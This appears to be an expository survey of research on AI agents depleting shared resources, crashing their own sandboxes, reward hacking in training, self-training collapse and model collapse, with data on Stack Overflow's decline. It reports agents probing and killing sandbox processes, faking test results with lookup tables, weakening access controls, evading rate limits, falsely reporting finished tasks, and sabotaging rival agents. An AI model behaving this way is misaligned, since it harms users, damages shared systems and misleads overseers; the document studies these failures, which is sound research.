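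Much of the failure seems to have come from agents not working out how much they could sustainably catch from the lake. In a separate test without group interaction, models chose a sustainable catch at most 30 percent of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource for longer in the full game. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, groups lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also told the agents the safe limit, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the moral prompt from the effect of that information.

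*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a prompt that leaves the calculation to the agents. The prompt has them first consider whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same thing. In the paper's example from the GovSim lake, all five agents chose 10 tons in the first month, although nobody had proposed that figure.

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) told agents in a game of industry and war that using green energy would regenerate a shared biosphere, when it only slowed the loss. The agents depleted the biosphere less when they had information about how much was left or about whether their neighbours had kept their word.

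### Agents that learn by trial and error

Before researchers tested language models, they studied the commons with agents that learn from reward alone. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents harvest apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. If agents pick an area bare, nothing grows there again until the game restarts. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group of twelve began by wandering at random, which left plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they picked well enough to strip the field. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

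The group recovered through conflict. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. After about 1,500 games, agents increasingly used the beam to keep others away from the apples, which left fewer pickers at any moment and let the trees regrow. With the beam disabled, the behaviour the group learned was much less sustainable. When only one of the twelve agents had a beam, it took over a territory by force, harvested it sustainably, as a private owner might, and collected more than the rest.

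The learning rule can also favour restraint. An ordinary learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings and looks for its own best response to them. In *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026), an agent updates its estimates only after rounds in which everyone happened to choose the same action. It therefore learns what happens when everyone takes a little or everyone takes a lot, but not what it could gain by taking more than the others. With this rule, up to 200 agents sustained the GovSim fishery with equal catches. The rule suits copies of one system, which are likely to reason alike. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it is vulnerable to an agent that does not follow it.

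### Hundreds of agents

In a larger group, each member has less reason to hold back because it bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 agents. To make this practical, they had each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program, and the programs played the games. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half asked for a "Selfish" one.

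In one of the games, players share a renewable resource for 20 rounds. Each round, a restrained player takes half of its equal share of the stock, and an intensive player takes its full share. If everyone is restrained, the stock regrows completely. If everyone is intensive, it disappears for good. By the game's formula, one intensive player reduces the next round's stock by 16 percent in a group of four and by less than 1 percent in a group of 64. In both cases, that player doubles its immediate take.

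Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. They scored the groups' total earnings from 0 percent (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best). In groups of four, 56 percent of users still chose the Collective attitude at the end, and the score was 91 percent. In groups of 64, only 19 percent did, and the score was 15 percent.

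The mechanism is probably the one that protected prudent phages when migration was local. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four consists entirely of them. These groups preserve the stock and earn well, so others copy them. A group of 64 will almost certainly include Selfish users, who can exploit the others' restraint. The results depended on how strongly users preferred to copy higher earners, but the risk was always greater in larger groups.

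Asking for a Collective strategy did not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies preserved the resource well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even an entirely Collective group scored only about 50 percent. A developer who tested Gemini only in small groups would have missed this decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote Collective strategies that scored well at every group size.

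The programs could not talk or punish anyone, and they saw only how many players had been restrained in the previous round. Some real systems are similar. Willis and colleagues give the example of AI assistants that belong to different users and share an online service that can handle only a limited number of requests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when agents from several organizations interact, failures can arise that no single organization's controls can address. Addressing those failures requires rules that apply to all the organizations involved.

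### Agents that vote on their own laws

Ostrom found that lasting commons tend to let users help change the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents on the GovSim lake this power. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and could draw on savings if it caught less. An agent that ran out of savings left the game for good. The agents could propose laws, written as short programs, that limited catches, fined members, moved savings or expelled someone. Software tested each proposal and previewed its effects for the voters. A law that won a majority stayed in force.

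Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. A run counted as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had expelled members.

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plentiful fish, no laws | 52.5% |
| Plentiful fish, laws by majority vote | 75% |
| Severe scarcity, no laws | 0% |
| Severe scarcity, laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Severe scarcity, one agent enacts laws alone | 15% |
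| Severe scarcity, majority vote and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Severe scarcity, majority vote and a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |

A full lake of 100 units yields 50 a round and five agents need only 35, yet almost half of the groups without laws still failed. Laws seemed to help, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the severe condition, the lake's capacity fell to 56 units, so the largest sustainable catch was 28, enough for exactly four agents.

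Agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. Across all runs with ordinary majority voting, laws whose preview named someone to be expelled made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. Rehm concludes that the vote, rather than a lack of ideas, stopped the agents from saving their groups. But the voters had some reason to object. Under severe scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone to expel would have expelled at least two agents, although a full lake could still feed four. To avoid collapse, the agents could have rejected those proposals and proposed expelling only one instead.

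To find out what made voters refuse, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when it would expel someone. When the law would expel a named agent immediately, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When it would expel someone only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody, 55 percent were. An immediate expulsion of one unnamed agent won only 15 percent, so hiding the name accounts for little of the difference. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it. They accepted a later loss but refused an immediate one, which looks like impatience again. However, a deferred expulsion might also never happen, which is a good reason to object to it less.

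The treasury made expulsion mostly unnecessary. At the lake's lowest capacity, five agents fall 7 units short each round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury's 100 units could cover the shortfall if the lake stayed full. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute those units. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five members, whereas all 11 that succeeded through extended reasoning had reduced their membership. Extended reasoning raised both the number of expulsion laws proposed and the share that passed.

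Small changes in wording also had large effects. Under severe scarcity, agents voted for their own expulsion 34 percent of the time when the ballot carried no extra note. Adding a note about their duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and adding an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a single prompt, in which they told each agent to protect its own service. Their agents might have used the energy reserve quite differently if the prompt had also mentioned a duty to the other three.

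## AI agents that break the systems they run on

An agent with command-line access can directly damage the machine it runs on, sometimes with a single command, whereas the agents that shared an energy reserve could deplete it only by requesting too much. Zarov and colleagues documented this kind of damage while training Avalon-M1-Mini, the model behind the teams of agents that crashed their own sandboxes.

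### Crashes and cheats in training

Each team had up to nine copies of the model, one of which acted as chief executive and hired the others. The copies shared a sandbox and worked under a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They trained in 147 environments, each a collection of automatically scored tasks such as proving theorems, trading or writing a compiler.

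In 25 of these environments, some agents probed the platform instead of working on the task. Some killed the program that carried out their commands or the process that kept the sandbox running, and others moved files that the operating system needed. Each of these acts ended the agent's own session. Zarov and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained credentials, so the agents apparently gained no wider access.

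These crashes were self-undermining, and the agent's teammates lost the sandbox too. Zarov and colleagues do not explain why the agents caused the crashes, but a plausible reason is that they did not know what their actions would do. One of the environments was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players exploit a system's weaknesses to find hidden text. Agents probed the platform in 23 of the exercise's 146 sessions. An agent whose task is to break into things has reason to try whatever it finds, and may not know which process its own sandbox depends on.

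Most of the problems in the training run left the sandbox working. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, the collections of code that define the tasks. The most widespread fault, found in 60 repositories, was leaking part of the correct answer, for example in the environment's feedback. An agent that uses a leaked answer gets reward it doesn't deserve, but it can do so again in the next session.

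In one environment, agents had to write a compiler for the programming language C and could see the programs used to test it. One agent stored the correct output for each program in a table and looked up the answers. It scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. In another environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a program format used in web browsers. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

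These reward hacks, like the one in CoastRunners, left the agents with everything they needed to keep scoring. The auditors ended the compiler trick by changing the test programs so that the table failed on 98.6 percent of them.

Many sessions also ended for reasons the agents didn't cause. In 49 repositories, the fixes dealt with problems such as stalled servers and programs that ran out of memory. A trainer who wants to discourage agents from crashing their sandboxes therefore has to decide how to treat sessions that ended for other reasons.

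### What a lost session teaches the model

Training removes self-destructive acts only if they lower the score. Avalon-M1-Mini made 16 attempts at each task. For most environments, the training method compared each attempt's score with the group average, then made the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. In the invented example below, four of the 16 attempts crash the sandbox and the other 12 finish with equal scores.

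| What happens to a crashed attempt | Score of a crashed attempt | Score of a finished attempt | Crashed attempt compared with average | Finished attempt compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer scores it zero | 0 | 0.5 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| It keeps the points earned before the crash | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| The trainer drops it | none | 0.5 | no signal | 0 |
| The crash raises its score | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.225 | −0.075 |
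| The trainer scores it zero, but finished attempts lose points | 0 | −0.5 | +0.375 | −0.125 |

Scoring crashed attempts as zero discourages crashes if finished attempts score higher. If a crashed attempt keeps the points it earned before the crash, the agent loses fewer points the later it crashes. If breaking something raises the score, training makes the agent break it more often.

The last row could describe a trading task in which most attempts lose money, so an attempt that crashes at the start scores above average. Zarov and colleagues guarded against a similar problem, in which agents avoid losses by doing nothing. In several environments where scores could be negative, they excluded from training any attempt that earned no reward. As a result, an agent that crashed one of those sandboxes before earning any reward would have learned nothing from the crash.

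On hard tasks, a score of zero for a crash may not deter an agent, because if all the honest attempts fail too, a crashed attempt is no worse than average. In one set of software-repair tasks, an audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions the agent had fetched published code from the internet instead of working out the repair. Those sessions averaged 0.58, and the rest averaged 0.05. Suppose an agent could get the same 0.58 by tampering with its sandbox, but scored zero whenever the tampering caused a crash. Tampering would then score higher on average than honest work if it succeeded more than about 9 percent of the time.

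Dropping crashed sessions from training can reward the behavior that causes the crashes. Suppose tampering succeeds one time in ten, with a score of 1, and crashes the sandbox the other nine times, while honest work scores 0.5. If crashes count as zero, tampering averages 0.1 and training discourages it. If the trainer drops the crashed sessions, or retries them until one finishes, only the successes remain and tampering appears to average 1. Training then strengthens the tampering, and crashes become more frequent. An agent heading for a bad grade could also avoid it by crashing the session. Zarov and colleagues rejected one design for their grading system partly because an agent could have forced an error and ended the session ungraded.

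Scoring every lost session as zero creates its own problem. Zarov and colleagues warn about "false zeros", the zero grades that an environment returns when the environment itself has failed. The model learns from them as if they were real results, and they do not occur at random. For example, a team that runs large programs is more likely to exhaust the memory, so false zeros could teach the model to avoid ambitious work.

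A better rule would give zeros for crashes that agents caused and drop sessions that crashed for other reasons. The researchers logged every command outside the sandbox, and a trainer could often use such logs to identify the crashes that agents caused. They do not report how they scored the sessions that agents ended themselves, or whether such crashes became rarer, so it is unclear whether this training run discouraged agents from causing crashes.

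All nine agents receive the same training signal, so when one crashes the sandbox and the team deservedly scores zero, training also discourages what the other eight were doing. Over many attempts, the harmful command should become distinguishable because low scores follow it more often than they follow the team's other actions, but crashes may be too rare to provide enough examples. Zarov and colleagues also penalized individual commands that returned errors. This penalty applies to the agent responsible, but only if the crashed session stays in the training data.

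Some agents that build up wealth have been trained with a method that penalizes ruin especially heavily. It adapts the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so as never to lose everything. Suppose a bet triples an agent's money 60 percent of the time and otherwise wipes it out. The average result is 1.8 times the original money, so training on average wealth would favour the bet. The adapted method raises wealth to the power of about 0.26 before averaging. The bet then scores 0.80 and leaving the money alone scores 1, so training favours not betting. A trainer could protect a sandbox in much the same way, by making its loss count for more than the points an agent might gain by risking it.

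### An agent that disabled its own email

An agent in everyday use does not get 16 attempts, and its mistakes affect real accounts and files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to a chat server. The agents could run commands and edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers worked with them and tried to make them fail.

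One agent disabled its own email program to keep a secret, because it had no tool for deleting a single email. It did this without any reliable check that the secret was gone. The agent needed email, which was one of its two main ways of communicating, and it might not have been able to restore the program alone, because the agents had needed a lot of human help to set up their email.

The agent had no rival for the email account, and it may have known what email was for. It fulfilled one request by giving up a program that later tasks might need, which has the same effect as impatience. A tool for deleting messages would probably have prevented the damage, because the agent could have removed the message and kept the program.

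Shapira and colleagues also observed agents that consumed resources without limit, and cases of denial of service, in which a system becomes too overloaded to respond. Each agent had 20 gigabytes of storage, and its software kept its long-term memory and daily logs as files, so an agent that filled the disk would be unable to save new memories. However, some of the researchers were deliberately trying to exhaust the agents' resources, so the results are better evidence of what people can induce an agent to do to itself than of how often it would do so unprompted.

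In several other cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. For example, an agent might say it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The agent loses nothing it needs, but its owner may rely on the false report.

### Meltdowns after ordinary errors

Most of the harm that researchers have recorded falls on users and bystanders. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or finding details on a web page, and simulated ordinary errors like a missing file or a website that refused further requests. They counted a run as a meltdown if the agent responded with unsafe behaviour of at least medium severity, such as searching unrelated files, contacting strangers or weakening security settings.

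Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 (65 percent) included a meltdown. In half of the meltdowns, the agent did not tell the user what it had done. Meltdowns occurred with every type of error and every combination of model and agent software. Setting the model to reason for longer did not make meltdowns less frequent.

The 65 percent is not a rate of self-undermining behaviour. Of the behaviours the researchers listed, changing the machine's access controls comes closest to breaking the machine. They recorded this 13 times in 144 GPT-5 runs where the agent lacked permission to read a file. Weakening the controls puts the machine's owner at risk but helps the agent, which can then read the file.

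An agent puts the systems it depends on at greater risk when it ignores limits on how often it may use a website, because those limits keep the site available to everyone. Jha and colleagues found that GPT-5 tried to get around such a limit in 44 of the 72 runs that had one. Getting around the limit helps the agent finish its task unless the website detects and blocks it.

In a trial run before the main study, an agent running on GPT-5.2 lost access to services it needed. It could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it guessed at other addresses and used search engines until they temporarily blocked it. It then found the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety tests, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. The OpenAI account that gave the agent access to its model was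 then flagged and blocked, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

The agent could not run without the account. Ignorance is the most likely cause, because nothing in a request for a missing text file suggests that reading other text files could make an agent lose access to its model. The agent lost the account because the company that supplied the model had a safeguard that reacted to what the agent was reading, not because the files did any damage. An agent that depends on other people's services can therefore undermine itself by doing something those people object to, even if it breaks nothing.

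This kind of safeguard protects people only if it acts in time, and it can deter an agent only if the agent expects it. It could also give the agent a reason to hide what it does. The agents' silence in half of the meltdowns does not prove concealment, since an agent may leave something out of a report simply because the user did not ask about it.

Knowing that an action is wrong may not stop a model from taking it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognizes these actions as transgressions while it takes them. Explaining the rules more clearly would not correct this behaviour, although it might help an agent that does not know what it depends on.

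### Agents that disable one another

Agents can also take away what other agents need. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Each model tested went through 120 episodes of up to four hours.

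All the models soon treated the other agents as saboteurs and sabotaged them in return. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out.

Locking out a rival was not self-undermining. The locked-out agent lost access it needed but had not caused the loss, and the winner could carry on with its task. Together, the three agents could still ruin the machine they all depended on. One agent, running on the model Mythos Preview, considered locking out its rivals because the alternative was "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the version of the program in actual use). People had created this rivalry by giving the agents incompatible instructions.

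Newer models were better at ending the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many successful episodes, the agents explained their conflicting instructions to one another, removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. A model that is better at computer work can also attack faster, and it might do permanent damage before any truce.

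A truce preserves the shared machine but cannot satisfy all three sets of instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. One agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) expects that more aggressive reinforcement learning could make small mistakes lead to such conflicts even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. Anderson also argues that training agents to withstand one another may tie them more closely to their current goals and make them harder for people to correct.

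Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to the overuse of a commons. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. All the agents needed the system, but each had the same incentive to overuse it as a boat owner in an open-access fishery. Anthropic does not say how many requests the system accepts when it isn't flooded, so we can't tell from these figures how much work the agents lost. Unlike a fish stock, a flooded queue can recover as soon as the requests stop.

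Copies of one model may overload a shared system faster than people would, because they tend to have the same idea at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 copies on a programming project, 18 of them created a separate line of work in the shared code and gave it the same name. Hardin's herders add animals gradually and have time to notice the pasture getting worse, but a group of identical agents could go from light use to overload in one step.

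Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share such a system, much as Ostrom's communities made their own rules. It cautions that this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The system's operator could instead limit how many requests each agent may send. The operator would have to enforce the limit, because the agents in Jha and colleagues' study often looked for a way around one.

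## Models that spoil their own training signal or data

Training a model on its own answers, or on text that earlier models wrote, can gradually reduce what models can learn from later training. This damage happens without any visible failure, unlike a sandbox crash, after which a trainer can restart the session and lose little.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems normally requires an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, without one. They had the model attempt each problem 32 times and treated the most common final answer as correct. Attempts that reached this answer earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. Training made the rewarded attempts more likely, then continued with new problems.

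This helps at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes. The most common of 32 answers is then almost always correct, so the model learns from labels far more accurate than its average attempt. But if it makes one particular mistake 40 percent of the time and is right only 30 percent, the most common answer is usually wrong, and training makes the mistake more frequent.

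He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that each round of an idealized version of this training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 percent over four rounds, whether or not it is correct. They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a similar reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

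Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With two of the sets, self-training raised accuracy about as much as training with a real answer key did. With the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy initially rose just as fast as with the key. After 400 to 600 training steps, it peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy, about 75 percent of the level that training with the key eventually reached, and then collapsed.

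The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with "1" and some meaningless text. This earns the full reward because the model's answers to each problem always match. A model that solved every problem would earn no more and is much harder to produce.

The collapsed model earns a high reward, as did the boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners. However, the votes were useful only because some attempts disagreed with the majority, and those attempts were wrong more often. Once all the attempts agree, they earn the same reward, so the model learns almost nothing from comparing them and has used up its own training signal. The cause is closest to selection without foresight, since each update strengthens whatever won the latest vote.

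### When wrong answers add up

Wrong majority answers do little harm early in training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the updates that majority votes and real answer keys produce from the same attempts. When averaged over enough problems, the two kinds of update pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, in all five models tested. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, because the updates from the other problems in the batch alter the same parameters.

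Unrelated errors in the rewards cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the correct rewards at random, the update kept its direction. By their formula, it shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 40 percent of its size, which only slows learning. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, the errors all pushed the update the same way and changed its direction.

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. Small sets were stable even when they were full of errors. In one run, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 problems, yet accuracy on other tests still improved. Better settings delayed the collapse on large sets, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

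*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation using a mathematical model in which each problem has its own parameter and all the problems share another, which might represent a general preference for a particular answer. With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so a larger set takes longer to settle on its separate answers. Every problem pushes on the shared parameter, so any small bias in it grows equally fast whatever the size of the set. A small set settles on its answers before the bias matters, but in a large set the bias has time to grow first and ends up determining all the answers.

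The number of problems needed to cause a collapse is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is how strongly each problem depends on the shared parameter. In Ding's test on a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory was no better at predicting which runs would collapse than a forecast that all of them would.

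*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the majority's accuracy keeps falling before a collapse, and that hiding the wrong labels from the model stabilizes training. This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong labels cancel out. Both findings could be right if the errors are unrelated at first and become more alike as training continues. Wilson and colleagues saw no such change at the points in training they examined, so their data can't show when it would happen.

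Trainers can avoid the collapse with modest effort. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could decide when to stop training using correct answers for 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems. Taking the majority labels from a frozen copy of the original model also kept training stable, with similar accuracy, because the model being trained could no longer change them. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented a collapse for at least three passes through the data.

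### Training on generated data

Models can also degrade when each generation trains on text or images that the previous one produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. (In the work of He and colleagues, the same term refers to the failure of self-reward, which happens within a single model.) The main cause is that a finite sample leaves things out. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on a sample that omits the disease cannot pass information about it to the next model.

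The normal distribution, or bell curve, is a simple example. We draw n values from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and fit a new curve to them. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. This estimate is too small on average because the sampled values are closer to their own mean than to the true mean. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives its expected value as the true variance multiplied by 1 − 1/n. If we keep fitting each new curve to n values drawn from the previous one, the expected variance after t rounds is (1 − 1/n)^t.

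| Sample size n | Expected variance after 10 rounds | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Rounds until it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 693 |

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even with the common correction of dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50 percent rise followed by a 50 percent fall leaves only 75 percent of the original variance. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up, while a typical run with samples of 100 loses about 1 percent of its variance each round.

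The mean of the curve also drifts. With the corrected estimate and samples of 100, its expected squared error after 100 rounds is as large as the original variance. In Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this growth comes from the drift in the mean rather than the loss of variance.

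Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The fifth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. Schaeffer and colleagues read an earlier version of the paper as showing that prediction error rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

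### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that AI developers do not throw away their old data each time they train a model. The researchers trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose when the stories each model generated replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the originals and all the stories generated since.

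They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the error is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up 1/i of the collection, and its noise adds 1/i² as much error as the first batch's did. The total error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

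Dataset size is not the main reason that keeping the original data protects models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the dataset grow just as large but filled it entirely with the latest model's stories, quality still declined, though more slowly. Keeping the original data also protected some kinds of model less well than others. A series of models that generated faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

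Even when the error stays below a limit, it can be much larger than it would have been with real data. In the regression, the error after 100 batches was 1.63 times the first model's. If all 100 batches had been real data, it would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the regression collapses even when the data accumulate.

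Some of the dispute over model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers delete their data, whereas real training sets have grown. Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Schaeffer and colleagues still consider the loss of rare material a real threat that could particularly affect marginalized groups.

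Turgeman and Tirer study how much new human data is enough when nobody can tell it apart from generated data. In their model, each new batch mixes the two and is added to all the earlier ones. Any fixed share of human data, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one. A shrinking share can also be enough if it shrinks slowly. By their criterion, with equal batch sizes, the human share in batch t can fall as 1/log t but not as 1/√t.

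However, recovery can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves at the same rate as with purely real data, but if nine tenths is generated, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. These theorems concern bell curves, but an experiment with an image generator fitted the same pattern. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

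Developers can therefore largely protect themselves by keeping the human text they already have. Copying a text does not use it up, so an archive from before chatbots remains useful for everything people had written by then. But it contains nothing about later events or software, so developers still need people to keep writing about those.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers used to post many of their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site whose archive is useful for training models to code. The table shows the number of new questions reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

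| Period | New questions | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | – |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | – |

Stack Overflow's 1,442 questions in July 2026 were 99.3 percent below its monthly peak in March 2014. Counts vary somewhat between sources, but the trend is the same. For December 2025, PPC Land gives 3,314 questions and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862.

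Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* stresses that the number of questions on Stack Overflow peaked long before generative AI. It fell from a little over 200,000 a month at its peak to an average of about 111,000 a month in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the very end of that year, so almost half of the fall came before the launch. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* reports that the decline accelerated afterward.

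The kinds of questions that disappeared are better evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, which found that in the months after the launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,700 a month. One would expect this pattern if people took routine questions to a chatbot but still needed other programmers for unfamiliar ones.

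That division of labour has not lasted, at least on Stack Overflow. In July 2026, the site received fewer questions in total than the earlier increase in new kinds of questions. Programmers may be solving unfamiliar problems with AI too, or discussing them elsewhere, and counts from one site are not enough to tell which.

### Wikipedia and who pays

Wikipedia has lost a much smaller share of its readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It attributed the fall to social media and generative AI, including search engines that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's own content. It did not estimate how much of the fall was due to AI alone.

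AI developers also directly raise Wikipedia's costs by sending crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. Their traffic is more expensive because they also request obscure pages that the main data centres have to supply, while people tend to read the same popular pages, which nearby servers can store.

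The foundation and its donors pay for this traffic, and a site with fewer readers may attract fewer volunteers and donations. A developer who crawls the site is like a herder who adds an animal to Hardin's pasture, because the site and its other users bear most of the cost. Charging for heavy use would shift some of that cost to developers.

When programmers ask a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the loss falls partly on the company that runs the site and partly on programmers who would have found an answer there later. The chatbot may solve the same problem, but other people can't look up the conversation. The chatbot's developer can learn from it if the terms of service allow this, and Shumailov and colleagues expect data on how people interact with language models to become more valuable. Developers without many users could therefore lose a free source of data while their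 largest competitors gain a private one.

### Substitutes for human data

So far, Stack Overflow's decline looks more like harm to others than self-undermining optimization. It would be self-undermining for AI developers only if it made their later models worse than they would otherwise have been, and the drop in questions doesn't show that. AI developers may have found substitutes, which, like a pathogen's second host, would give them less reason to preserve the original source.

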